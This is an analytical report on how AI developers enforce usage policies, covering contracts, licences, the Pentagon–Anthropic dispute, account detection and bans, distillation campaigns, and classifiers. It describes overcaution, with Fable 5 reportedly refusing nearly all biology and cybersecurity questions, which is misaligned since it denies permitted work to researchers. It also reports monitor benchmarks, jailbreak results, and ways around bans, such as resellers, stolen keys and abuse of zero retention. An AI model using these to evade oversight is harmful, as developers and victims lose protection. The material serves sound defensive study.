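Most American courts enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, enforces terms that users click to accept, but not terms merely posted on a site. A notice beside a sign-in button falls between the two.

Even a valid contract can fail if it conflicts with federal copyright law, which overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that amount to copyright by another name. Courts disagree about how far this goes:

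- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a contract binds only the two parties to it, so it is not equivalent to a copyright, which binds everyone. Many courts follow this view.
- In a 2022 case, the website Genius accused Google of copying its song transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics. The Second Circuit rejected the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which is the province of copyright law.
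- In 2024, a California judge rejected contract claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts and sold the data. X did not own the posts, and the judge thought it was trying to set up a private copyright system.

On this analysis, the clause most likely to fail is a ban on using a model's outputs to train a competitor, a process called distillation. Like Genius, the developer would be trying to restrict the copying of material it does not own. Such a ban also limits competition, which gives courts another reason to reject it. Henderson and Lemley are more optimistic about clauses against harmful uses and expect some narrow, specific ones to survive. If a group used ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign, for example, OpenAI could argue that it objected to the deception, not to the copying of text.

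Their argument is open to doubt. They acknowledge that a developer might win before a court that follows *ProCD*, and the judge in the X case distinguished terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. Large companies are the customers most likely to negotiate, so a developer's legal claim may be strongest against the customers that a contract already deters best.

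Newman and Sawicki have almost the opposite worry. They fear that developers will use online terms, which American courts treat as contracts, to deprive users of legal remedies. They also cite research showing that a void clause can still intimidate people. These positions are compatible, because a cautious firm may obey a clause that no court would enforce.

The previous section's example roughly illustrates how legal uncertainty affects deterrence. In it, a software firm weighed a $50,000 gain from breaking a usage policy against a 5% chance of losing $2 million. Suppose $1.5 million of that loss would come from a lawsuit and the rest from lost contracts. If the developer has only a 30% chance of winning the suit, the firm's expected loss falls from $100,000 to $47,500, and it breaks the policy. But if defending the suit would cost the firm $200,000 whatever the result, its expected loss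 rises to $57,500, and it complies. Henderson and Lemley likewise expect some corporate users to comply just to avoid litigation they would probably win.

No such calculation applies to someone who never accepted the terms. If a user posts a model's answers online and a rival company trains on them, the rival has not breached any contract. The developer might have a claim against the user, but the user could be an individual with little money, and most developers allow users to share outputs anyway.

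### Ending service without going to court

A developer that runs its own model can close a user's account even if its legal claim is weak, without proving damages or finding out where the user lives. Henderson and Lemley consider this the more practical way to enforce terms for closed models, whose weights stay with the developer.

Suspension hurts some users far more than others. A software firm whose only product runs on Claude could lose its business overnight, so it might fear suspension more than a lawsuit that takes years. The fraud ring in the earlier example loses an account worth $200. Both keep any outputs they have already collected.

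Closing the account may also strengthen a later legal claim. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access does not violate the Act merely by breaking the rules for using that access. Henderson and Lemley think a developer would have a better case against someone who bypasses its login system than against a user who talks a model into answering a request it should refuse. They consider it a stretch to call the latter hacking. It is less clear how the law would treat a banned user who signs up again under another name.

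### Licences for models that anyone can download

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot see how they use it or cut off their access. Users can also modify the weights to remove trained refusals. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, even the licence may have little legal force.

Many popular open-weight models have licences that don't restrict how they are used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 use permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Under the standard definition of open source, a licence cannot exclude particular fields of use, such as weapons development. A developer who wants to exclude one has to write a separate policy or choose a different kind of licence.

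Developers have trouble keeping restrictions attached to a model even when they require others to pass them on. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a model, or a modified version of it, to include the licence. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which examines two million models on the hosting site Hugging Face, finds that licences tend to become more permissive as people adapt one model into another. The paper attributes this to pressure towards openness, which it says outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

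Researchers call the loss of licence terms as models are reused "license drift", and the biggest losses occur when developers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched public code on GitHub for programs that used popular Hugging Face models. They checked that each program actually called the model, then compared the licences. Only 0.4% of the applications kept a machine-learning licence, the category that includes licences with restrictions on use. They classed 35.5% of all the links between a model and an application as licence violations, most of which involved replacing a machine-learning licence with a permissive one.

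The violation rate depends heavily on how the licences are interpreted. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, the rate fell to 3.2%. They argue that those rules overlook duties specific to AI licences, especially the duty to include the original terms with an application. Their own system counts this omission as a violation even if the developer is entitled to license the rest of the code differently.

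A later study by the same team, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It found that machine-learning licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application, which is higher than the earlier figure but still very low. For example, 321 applications with a known licence used the code-writing model StarCoder, and 314 of them had dropped its licence category. The study covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, which may partly explain why the two figures differ.

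Neither study shows that anybody used a model for a forbidden purpose. An application that drops StarCoder's licence might be a harmless code editor. Dropping the licence still matters, because licences work mainly on people who would obey them if they knew about them. Once the licence is gone, a compliant firm further down the supply chain has no obvious way to learn that the model's developer prohibited, say, surveillance.

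Restrictive licences do not seem to have led model developers to sue the worst offenders. The licences for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, almost universally ban the kind of harassment involved in making sexual images of real people without consent. Henderson and Lemley found no lawsuits by model developers over such use. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that used modified open models to make these images. That office could rely on public law, which applies even to people who never accepted a licence.

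### The dispute with the Pentagon

A sufficiently powerful customer can demand that the developer delete a clause, rather than obey or evade it as the users in these examples do. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 in connection with military operations, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

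Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

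The Pentagon's demand is some evidence that the prohibitions had an effect, since a customer that intended to ignore them could have kept the contract and said nothing. The Pentagon may have objected on principle to a supplier setting limits, but it evidently did not think the clauses were meaningless. Because of them, Anthropic lost a customer that took them seriously, though it would have kept one that was willing to break them quietly. Adverse selection would begin this way, but we can't tell from one unusual customer whether it is common.

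The designation led to two cases. The Pentagon had used two different laws to label the company a risk, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

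The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a national security risk.

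According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the government's central objection is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The argument is stronger when it covers the supplier's technical influence as well as its contract. A commander has to know that a system will work during an operation. If the supplier can alter the model, train it to refuse certain requests or withdraw access, its employees share control over military decisions, although voters did not choose them and officers cannot give them orders.

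This matters even if nobody at the company is hostile. Its staff might sincerely define mass surveillance more broadly than the government's lawyers do, or the model might refuse a request at the wrong moment because of a restriction designed for civilians. The two sides can argue about a contract clause in court afterwards, but a technical restriction takes effect immediately. The military also can't quickly replace a deeply embedded model. So it is safer for the government to avoid depending on such a supplier, even if it trusts the people who run the company today.

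This is a good reason to buy from someone else, or to insist on a version of the model that the supplier cannot change. It is a weaker reason to label the supplier a security risk, since most software companies can alter their products through updates. The California judge also found the government's conduct inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. A few days before the dispute peaked, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and the department kept negotiating with the company after the designation.

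On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. The September decision remained in force while the request was pending. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

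## Detecting violations and suspending accounts

A developer can suspend the account of someone it could never sue, but it first has to find that account among millions of others. Suspensions are more effective when the developer finds violators early and suspends few innocent customers by mistake.

### From a signal to a suspension

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a case can begin with an automated detection tool, the company's enforcement team, a partner's tip or public information. Suppose a classifier flags an account that sent 5,000 nearly identical requests overnight. Investigators can then look for other accounts under the same control. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which the clues included shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Investigators also review what the accounts were doing and, where the evidence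 allows, identify who was behind them. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the case to improve its classifiers and policies, and may share its findings with governments and other companies.

Linking accounts also gives the developer grounds to act sooner. Anthropic forbids users from evading a ban with another account or coordinating malicious activity across several accounts. Once investigators tie a new account to a banned user, they can close it before the user does any harm with it. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, because banning them one at a time is less effective.

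Sharing findings matters because one operation may use several developers' models. The September report describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Claude wrote messages from fake users, while other companies' models suggested replies for paid workers and made profile pictures. Each developer could see only its own part until Anthropic told the others.

### Misuse that no single request reveals

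The dating apps also show why a developer may need to look beyond a single conversation. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. The fraud was telling customers that they were talking to humans, which was not visible in any single conversation.

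Distillation is also hard to detect from a single request. A request for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

A user may also divide a harmful project into tasks that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether monitors could recognise this. The researchers wrote questions about biology and cybersecurity that safety-trained models refuse and weaker models cannot answer. They divided these questions into smaller ones, did the same with permitted questions from the same fields, and asked monitors to tell the two groups apart.

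Brown and colleagues rated each monitor by the chance that it would rank a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard classifier that processed one request at a time reached 0.60, or 0.76 after training on similar examples. They then had monitors score up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests together. The trained classifier improved only to 0.79, but a larger language model went from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms still rose significantly when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic. The test assumed that the developer could trace every request to one user, which is difficult when someone uses a network of fake accounts.

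In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) asked whether monitors raise the alarm in time. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tested 17 monitor configurations on them. In some transcripts the user had divided up a harmful goal, while in others a harmful instruction reached the agent through a tool, for example in an email. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well on the usual measure, scoring 0.95 on the divided goals and 0.99 on the instructions that came through tools.

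The monitors' timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as useful only if it came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before it completed the harmful goal. In one transcript, the agent decides to send a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that first flags the transcript at message 71 has classified it correctly, but too late to prevent the harm. By this standard, every monitor did poorly on the divided tasks.

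### Why most flags can be wrong

Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark. They allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which would be far too many for a developer that suspends every account it flags.

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It flags 90 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

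In general, let m be the share of accounts that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent accounts that it flags. The share of flags that are right is

m·d / (m·d + (1 − m)·f)

With f at 10%, the developer would flag about 100,000 innocent accounts, and fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be right.

A second review can help a great deal. Suppose investigators confirm 90% of the malicious accounts they review and mistakenly confirm 2% of the innocent ones.

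| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 81 | about 20 | 80% |

With the review, the developer avoids closing about 980 innocent customers' accounts but leaves nine more malicious accounts open. If each review takes half an hour and an investigator costs $100 an hour, the 1,090 reviews cost $54,500, or about $670 for each malicious account closed. The malicious accounts also stay active while they await review, unless the developer limits them. Review will help less if reviewers see only the evidence the detector used, because they will tend to repeat its mistakes.

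Linking accounts before review can narrow the search to a group with a higher share of malicious accounts. Suppose investigators find 500 accounts that share a payment method with a known fraud ring, and half of them are malicious. The same detector would flag 225 malicious accounts and probably no innocent ones. But a shared payment method could also belong to a large employer, in which case the developer would be searching a group with hardly any malicious accounts.

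### A study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigations had identified the accounts. Guru and colleagues chose these from a larger number of bans because there was enough detail to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

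Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 according to the threat the user posed, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think attackers are using AI for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

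The most dangerous users were hard to recognise by the usual signs, technical skill and the number of techniques they tried. Both correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28 and r = 0.27, respectively). An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used 30 techniques and got the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk users tried more than 30. The campaign stood out because its operators had Claude carry out many stages of an attack with little human direction. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques could have ranked it alongside much less serious cases.

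The clearest sign of high risk was using AI to move through a network after breaking in. The 54 users who did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. But a developer that waits for this sign will act only after the first break-in.

The study provides little evidence of how well detection works overall, because all 832 users in it had been caught. It doesn't estimate how many others Anthropic missed, or how many of the 832 returned under new names.

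### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's disclosures about distillation give more information about what happens after a ban. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 667 exchanges per account, which an ordinary software engineer might make in a few weeks. But usage varied widely. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged several thousand each.

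MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Resellers supplied the accounts and replaced them as Anthropic banned them. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to spot.

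A larger case followed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported that Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report put the total between May and July at over 151 million exchanges, which partly overlaps with the earlier count. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, more than the average account in the February campaigns made altogether.

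Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The ban presumably caused Alibaba some loss, but the company evidently had replacement accounts ready.

DeepSeek and Moonshot also continued after Anthropic named them in February. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in its February disclosure, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July in its September report. Moonshot's total rose from 3.4 million to over 23 million between May and July. Some of the increase could reflect better detection, but if Anthropic has identified the companies correctly, neither stopped after being banned and publicly accused.

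Anthropic made those attributions itself, based on technical records such as network addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies corroborated some of the February findings. But outsiders cannot inspect the account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls, which it has long supported.

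Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June accusation, according to the Reuters story in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, had no reply from Alibaba either. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said AI companies widely use distillation. In its September report, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

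The Chinese government has been more direct. Its commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as the government's first direct response to the accusations against Moonshot. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reported that the foreign ministry dismissed a US intelligence advisory on the subject as unfounded in September. The argument that distillation is widespread is a reasonable defence of the technique, but it does not answer the charge of using fake accounts.

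### When a ban deters

A banned user will open another account if they expect to get more from it than it costs. Let R be the cost of a replacement account, v the net value the user gets from it each day, and T the number of days before the developer closes it. The user returns if

v·T > R

A ban deters only when R is greater than v·T.

Suppose a fraud ring makes $50 a day from an account that costs $200 to replace. It breaks even after four days. If the developer takes ten days to find and suspend each account, the ring makes $500 and spends $200, so it keeps replacing them. The developer could deter it by finding accounts within four days, or by raising the replacement cost above $500, perhaps by checking the identities of users it flags.

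Linking accounts shortens T. If the ring has 20 accounts, the developer might take ten days to find the first but close the other 19 when they are two days old. The accounts last 2.4 days on average and earn $120 each, less than they cost.

The same reasoning applies to distillation. If a replacement account costs $20 and lasts for 667 exchanges, it pays for itself when each exchange is worth more than about three cents beyond the usage fee. A company that saves months of research by copying a better model's answers may value them at much more than that. If it has a second pool of accounts, it can keep copying without interruption after a ban.

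R is usually much higher for a legitimate business, because it would have to hide its identity and move its product to a new account.

### Stolen keys and innocent account holders

Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a secret code that the developer uses to identify and bill the customer. A thief who has the key can act as that customer.

The September report describes attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They stole a target's AI keys from its software suppliers, and one attacker used a key for about three weeks. During that time the attacker broke into a French retail chain and continued developing a shop for stolen payment cards.

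The thief pays nothing for the account and loses only the key when the developer cancels it. In the formula, R is the cost of stealing another key, which may be close to zero for someone who already has many stolen credentials. The legitimate holder is billed for the thief's usage, so three weeks at $300 a day would cost the holder $6,300 unless the developer refunded it.

When a thief uses a stolen key to attack a retailer, the developer's records appear to show a paying customer carrying out the attack, and that customer's long history of normal use may delay suspicion. Suspending the whole account stops the thief but also shuts down the customer's product. Cancelling only the stolen key and calling the customer does less damage, but investigators first have to realise that the key was stolen. A sudden change in behaviour is a clue, although a customer's behaviour also changes when it launches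 a new product.

### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives how many accounts the company banned and how many bans it reversed on appeal. The January edition has figures for the previous six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
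| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Share of bans overturned | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and appeals succeeded about three times as often. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it became more willing to admit them, or that more of the people who appealed had a good case.

The error rate could be well above 0.37%, because some wrongly banned users will not bother to appeal and others will switch to a competitor. If only one in five wrongly banned users appealed and won, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 210,000 accounts in six months, or 1.8% of the total. The total also includes bans for breaking any of Anthropic's terms, including its regional restrictions. A reseller's 20,000 fake accounts would count as 20,000 bans, which would lower the error rate without making suspension any less risky for an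 honest customer.

An appeal also doesn't help a customer until someone reads it. A security tester who loses access mid-job may miss the deadline even if Anthropic later apologises. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on the developer site DEV, points out that Anthropic's documentation describes warnings in some cases but does not clearly promise one before every suspension. It adds that a whole organisation can lose access. Organisation-wide bans work well against a reseller with thousands of accounts, but they also make each mistake more harmful.

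Giving users detailed reasons for a ban would make mistakes easier to challenge. It would also show malicious users how they were detected, so a developer might reasonably give a verified business a fuller explanation than it gives an anonymous account.

### Privacy and zero data retention

A developer can recognise a pattern across many requests only if it keeps some record of them. Under a zero-data-retention contract, it agrees not to store a customer's requests and answers after processing them. Hospitals and law firms might want this to protect their patients and clients. The developer can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but it can't read last week's requests when a new one looks suspicious.

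Malicious users can also benefit from a promise of zero data retention. The September report lists abuse of this promise among the ways that researchers linked to hostile states got around Anthropic's controls. Anthropic concludes that it can safely provide advanced help with biology only if it retains some data and has evidence about who the users are.

If a developer ended zero data retention for everyone, it might cause adverse selection by driving away hospitals and law firms, which have legal duties of confidentiality, while keeping criminals who were using false names anyway. The developer could reduce this effect by requiring retention only for its riskiest models, much as customers on Amazon's Bedrock must agree to share data before they can use Claude Fable 5.

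Investigations also expose innocent people's work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The people affected may not know they are using Claude. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, including one engineer's internal code and working passwords for several large Chinese companies. Anthropic's investigators learned what those customers had sent, even though the customers had chosen a different provider.

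### From "learn" to "suspect"

Anthropic's usage policies of June 2024 and September 2025 let the company act if "we learn" of a violation. The current policy requires only that "we suspect" one, as Rijo noted.

The new wording more accurately describes what detection can establish. In the earlier example, a flagged account has an 8% chance of being malicious, and even one that a reviewer has confirmed has only an 80% chance. A developer that waited until it had truly learned of a violation would leave many malicious accounts open.

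How much suspicion should be enough depends on the penalty. Let q be the probability that the user is violating the policy, H the harm that a penalty would prevent if so, and C the cost to the user if not. The penalty is worth imposing when q·H > (1 − q)·C, or equivalently when

q > C / (C + H)

Suppose suspending an account prevents $20,000 of harm if the user is malicious and costs an innocent user $5,000. The developer should suspend the account only if q, the probability that the user is malicious, is above 20%, so it should review a flagged account first. If a warning prevents $200 of harm on average when the user is malicious and costs an innocent user $5, it is worth sending when q is above 2.4%, and the developer could send one to every flagged account immediately. This is a good argument for the warnings and limits that Anthropic added to the policy at the same time.

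Anthropic has not promised to use its new discretion this way. The policy sets no minimum level of suspicion for each penalty, so the company could suspend a business based on one automated flag. The change matters less for personal accounts because the consumer terms already allowed Anthropic to suspend them at any time without notice.

A warning can correct a careless user, but it can also prompt a reseller with thousands of fake accounts to move its customers to new ones. If investigators are still tracing the rest of the reseller's network, the developer may do better to withhold warnings until it can close all the accounts at once.

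## Blocking requests at the model

A suspended user keeps any help the model has already given. Blocking stops the request or the answer, so the developer doesn't first have to find the account or work out who owns it. But the developer has to decide in advance which content to withhold, and that decision applies to everyone who asks.

### Three ways to withhold an answer

The first way to block a request is to train the model to refuse it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that developers usually start with a detailed written policy and then train on examples derived from it. A trained refusal adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and the model can take the whole conversation into account. But training makes refusal likely without guaranteeing it. In one of the Chinese surveillance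 operations that Anthropic described in September, Claude correctly refused a request, then complied when the user kept asking. In another, it complied over many sessions.

A separate classifier can block forbidden content even when the model doesn't refuse to produce it. It checks the request, the answer or both, and can cut off an answer partway through. The developer needs a written definition of the forbidden content, training examples, and enough computing power to check every exchange. The developer must also control the servers, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the classifier out.

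The third way is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The developer has to identify the material before training, but filtering it out can take little computing power. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a filter for biological threats that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models could still use harmful information supplied in the prompt, so the paper recommends additional safeguards. Removal also affects legitimate experts permanently, because the developer can't make an exception for a vetted virologist, as it could by switching off a classifier.

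### Users with nothing to lose

In the deterrence formula, blocking lowers the gain from a violation (b) and raises the effort it takes (e). Neither effect depends on the user's name, assets or country, so a block can stop a judgment-proof user whom a contract hardly affects.

In May 2026, for example, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to plan experiments on highly dangerous bird flu viruses. The work could have helped scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, but it could also have helped someone create one. The researcher had concealed their identity and was in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The contract had not kept them out, and they had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks before the company detected them.

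The classifiers did limit what the researcher got. They blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class of models, moving to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic estimates that the two models provided mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies.

This is Anthropic's judgment of its own safeguards, and it doesn't show what help the researcher may have got from other companies' models. Still, someone who spends weeks with a weak model probably couldn't get the same help from a stronger one. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm, and the block didn't require knowing the researcher's intent.

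### What classifiers catch and what they cost

Anthropic calls its main system Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution", a written set of rules about allowed and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples. The original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

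*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that greatly reduces both the extra computing and the mistaken refusals that classifiers cause. It starts with a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes while it writes an answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. A false alarm from the probe alone uses a little computing time but doesn't cause a refusal.

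The researchers had people attack four versions of the system using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recorded a high-risk flaw when one attack got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Attack attempts | High-risk flaws | Share of real traffic refused |
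|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| A cheaper classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

If the first system cost about as much as the original version, the last one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

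The improvement in security is less certain than the saving. Testers found one flaw in the last system in 198,000 attempts. At the third system's rate, they would have found between one and two, so this is weak evidence that the last system is safer. Even at the first system's rate, they would have found only about four. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert testers outside the main programme found broadly effective attacks on the third system, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

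An attack that gets past a classifier can still leave the attacker with a worse answer. Researchers measured this by applying two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult but harmless science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. In the formula, the classifier therefore reduced b even when it failed to stop the attack. The researchers warn that attackers can probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

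A developer may also report how well a classifier handles one known attack. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use it, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). That figure is little help in predicting how well the classifier will handle a new attack. Even the known attack may still work for a persistent user, since 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But somebody who triggers the classifier 99 times should be easy to detect, so blocking works better when the developer also monitors accounts.

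### Wrongful refusals

The refusal rate of 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower. But at 0.05%, a service with 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them, and most of those requests would probably be harmless because misuse is so rare.

The average also doesn't show which users are refused most. A toxicologist may encounter the classifier every day, even if a novelist never does. If 1% of requests concern biology or chemistry and all the refusals fall on them, the refusal rate for those requests is 5%, a hundred times the average.

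Fable 5's blocking was extremely broad. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when the model launched in June 2026. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of a broader set of tasks, mostly science questions, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM, as saying, "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related."

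Anthropic had expected complaints. It sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that they are less likely to miss a harmful one, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company counts secure coding, patching and incident response as benign, but the classifiers may still block such work if they can't clearly identify it as safe.

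Anthropic later narrowed the biology block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now explain lab results to a patient or help a doctor with clinical work. Virology and toxicology requests still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

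On a support page, Anthropic says it also charges for requests blocked before any answer appears if they triggered its classifiers for biology, distillation or the development of advanced AI models. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and Anthropic chose these categories because they had the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026. The charge makes repeated attacks more expensive, but a biologist whose harmless request triggers the classifier also pays it.

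### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that releases a model's weights can't rely on its own classifiers, so removing dangerous training data is one of the few blocks that can remain in the model after release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed its model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

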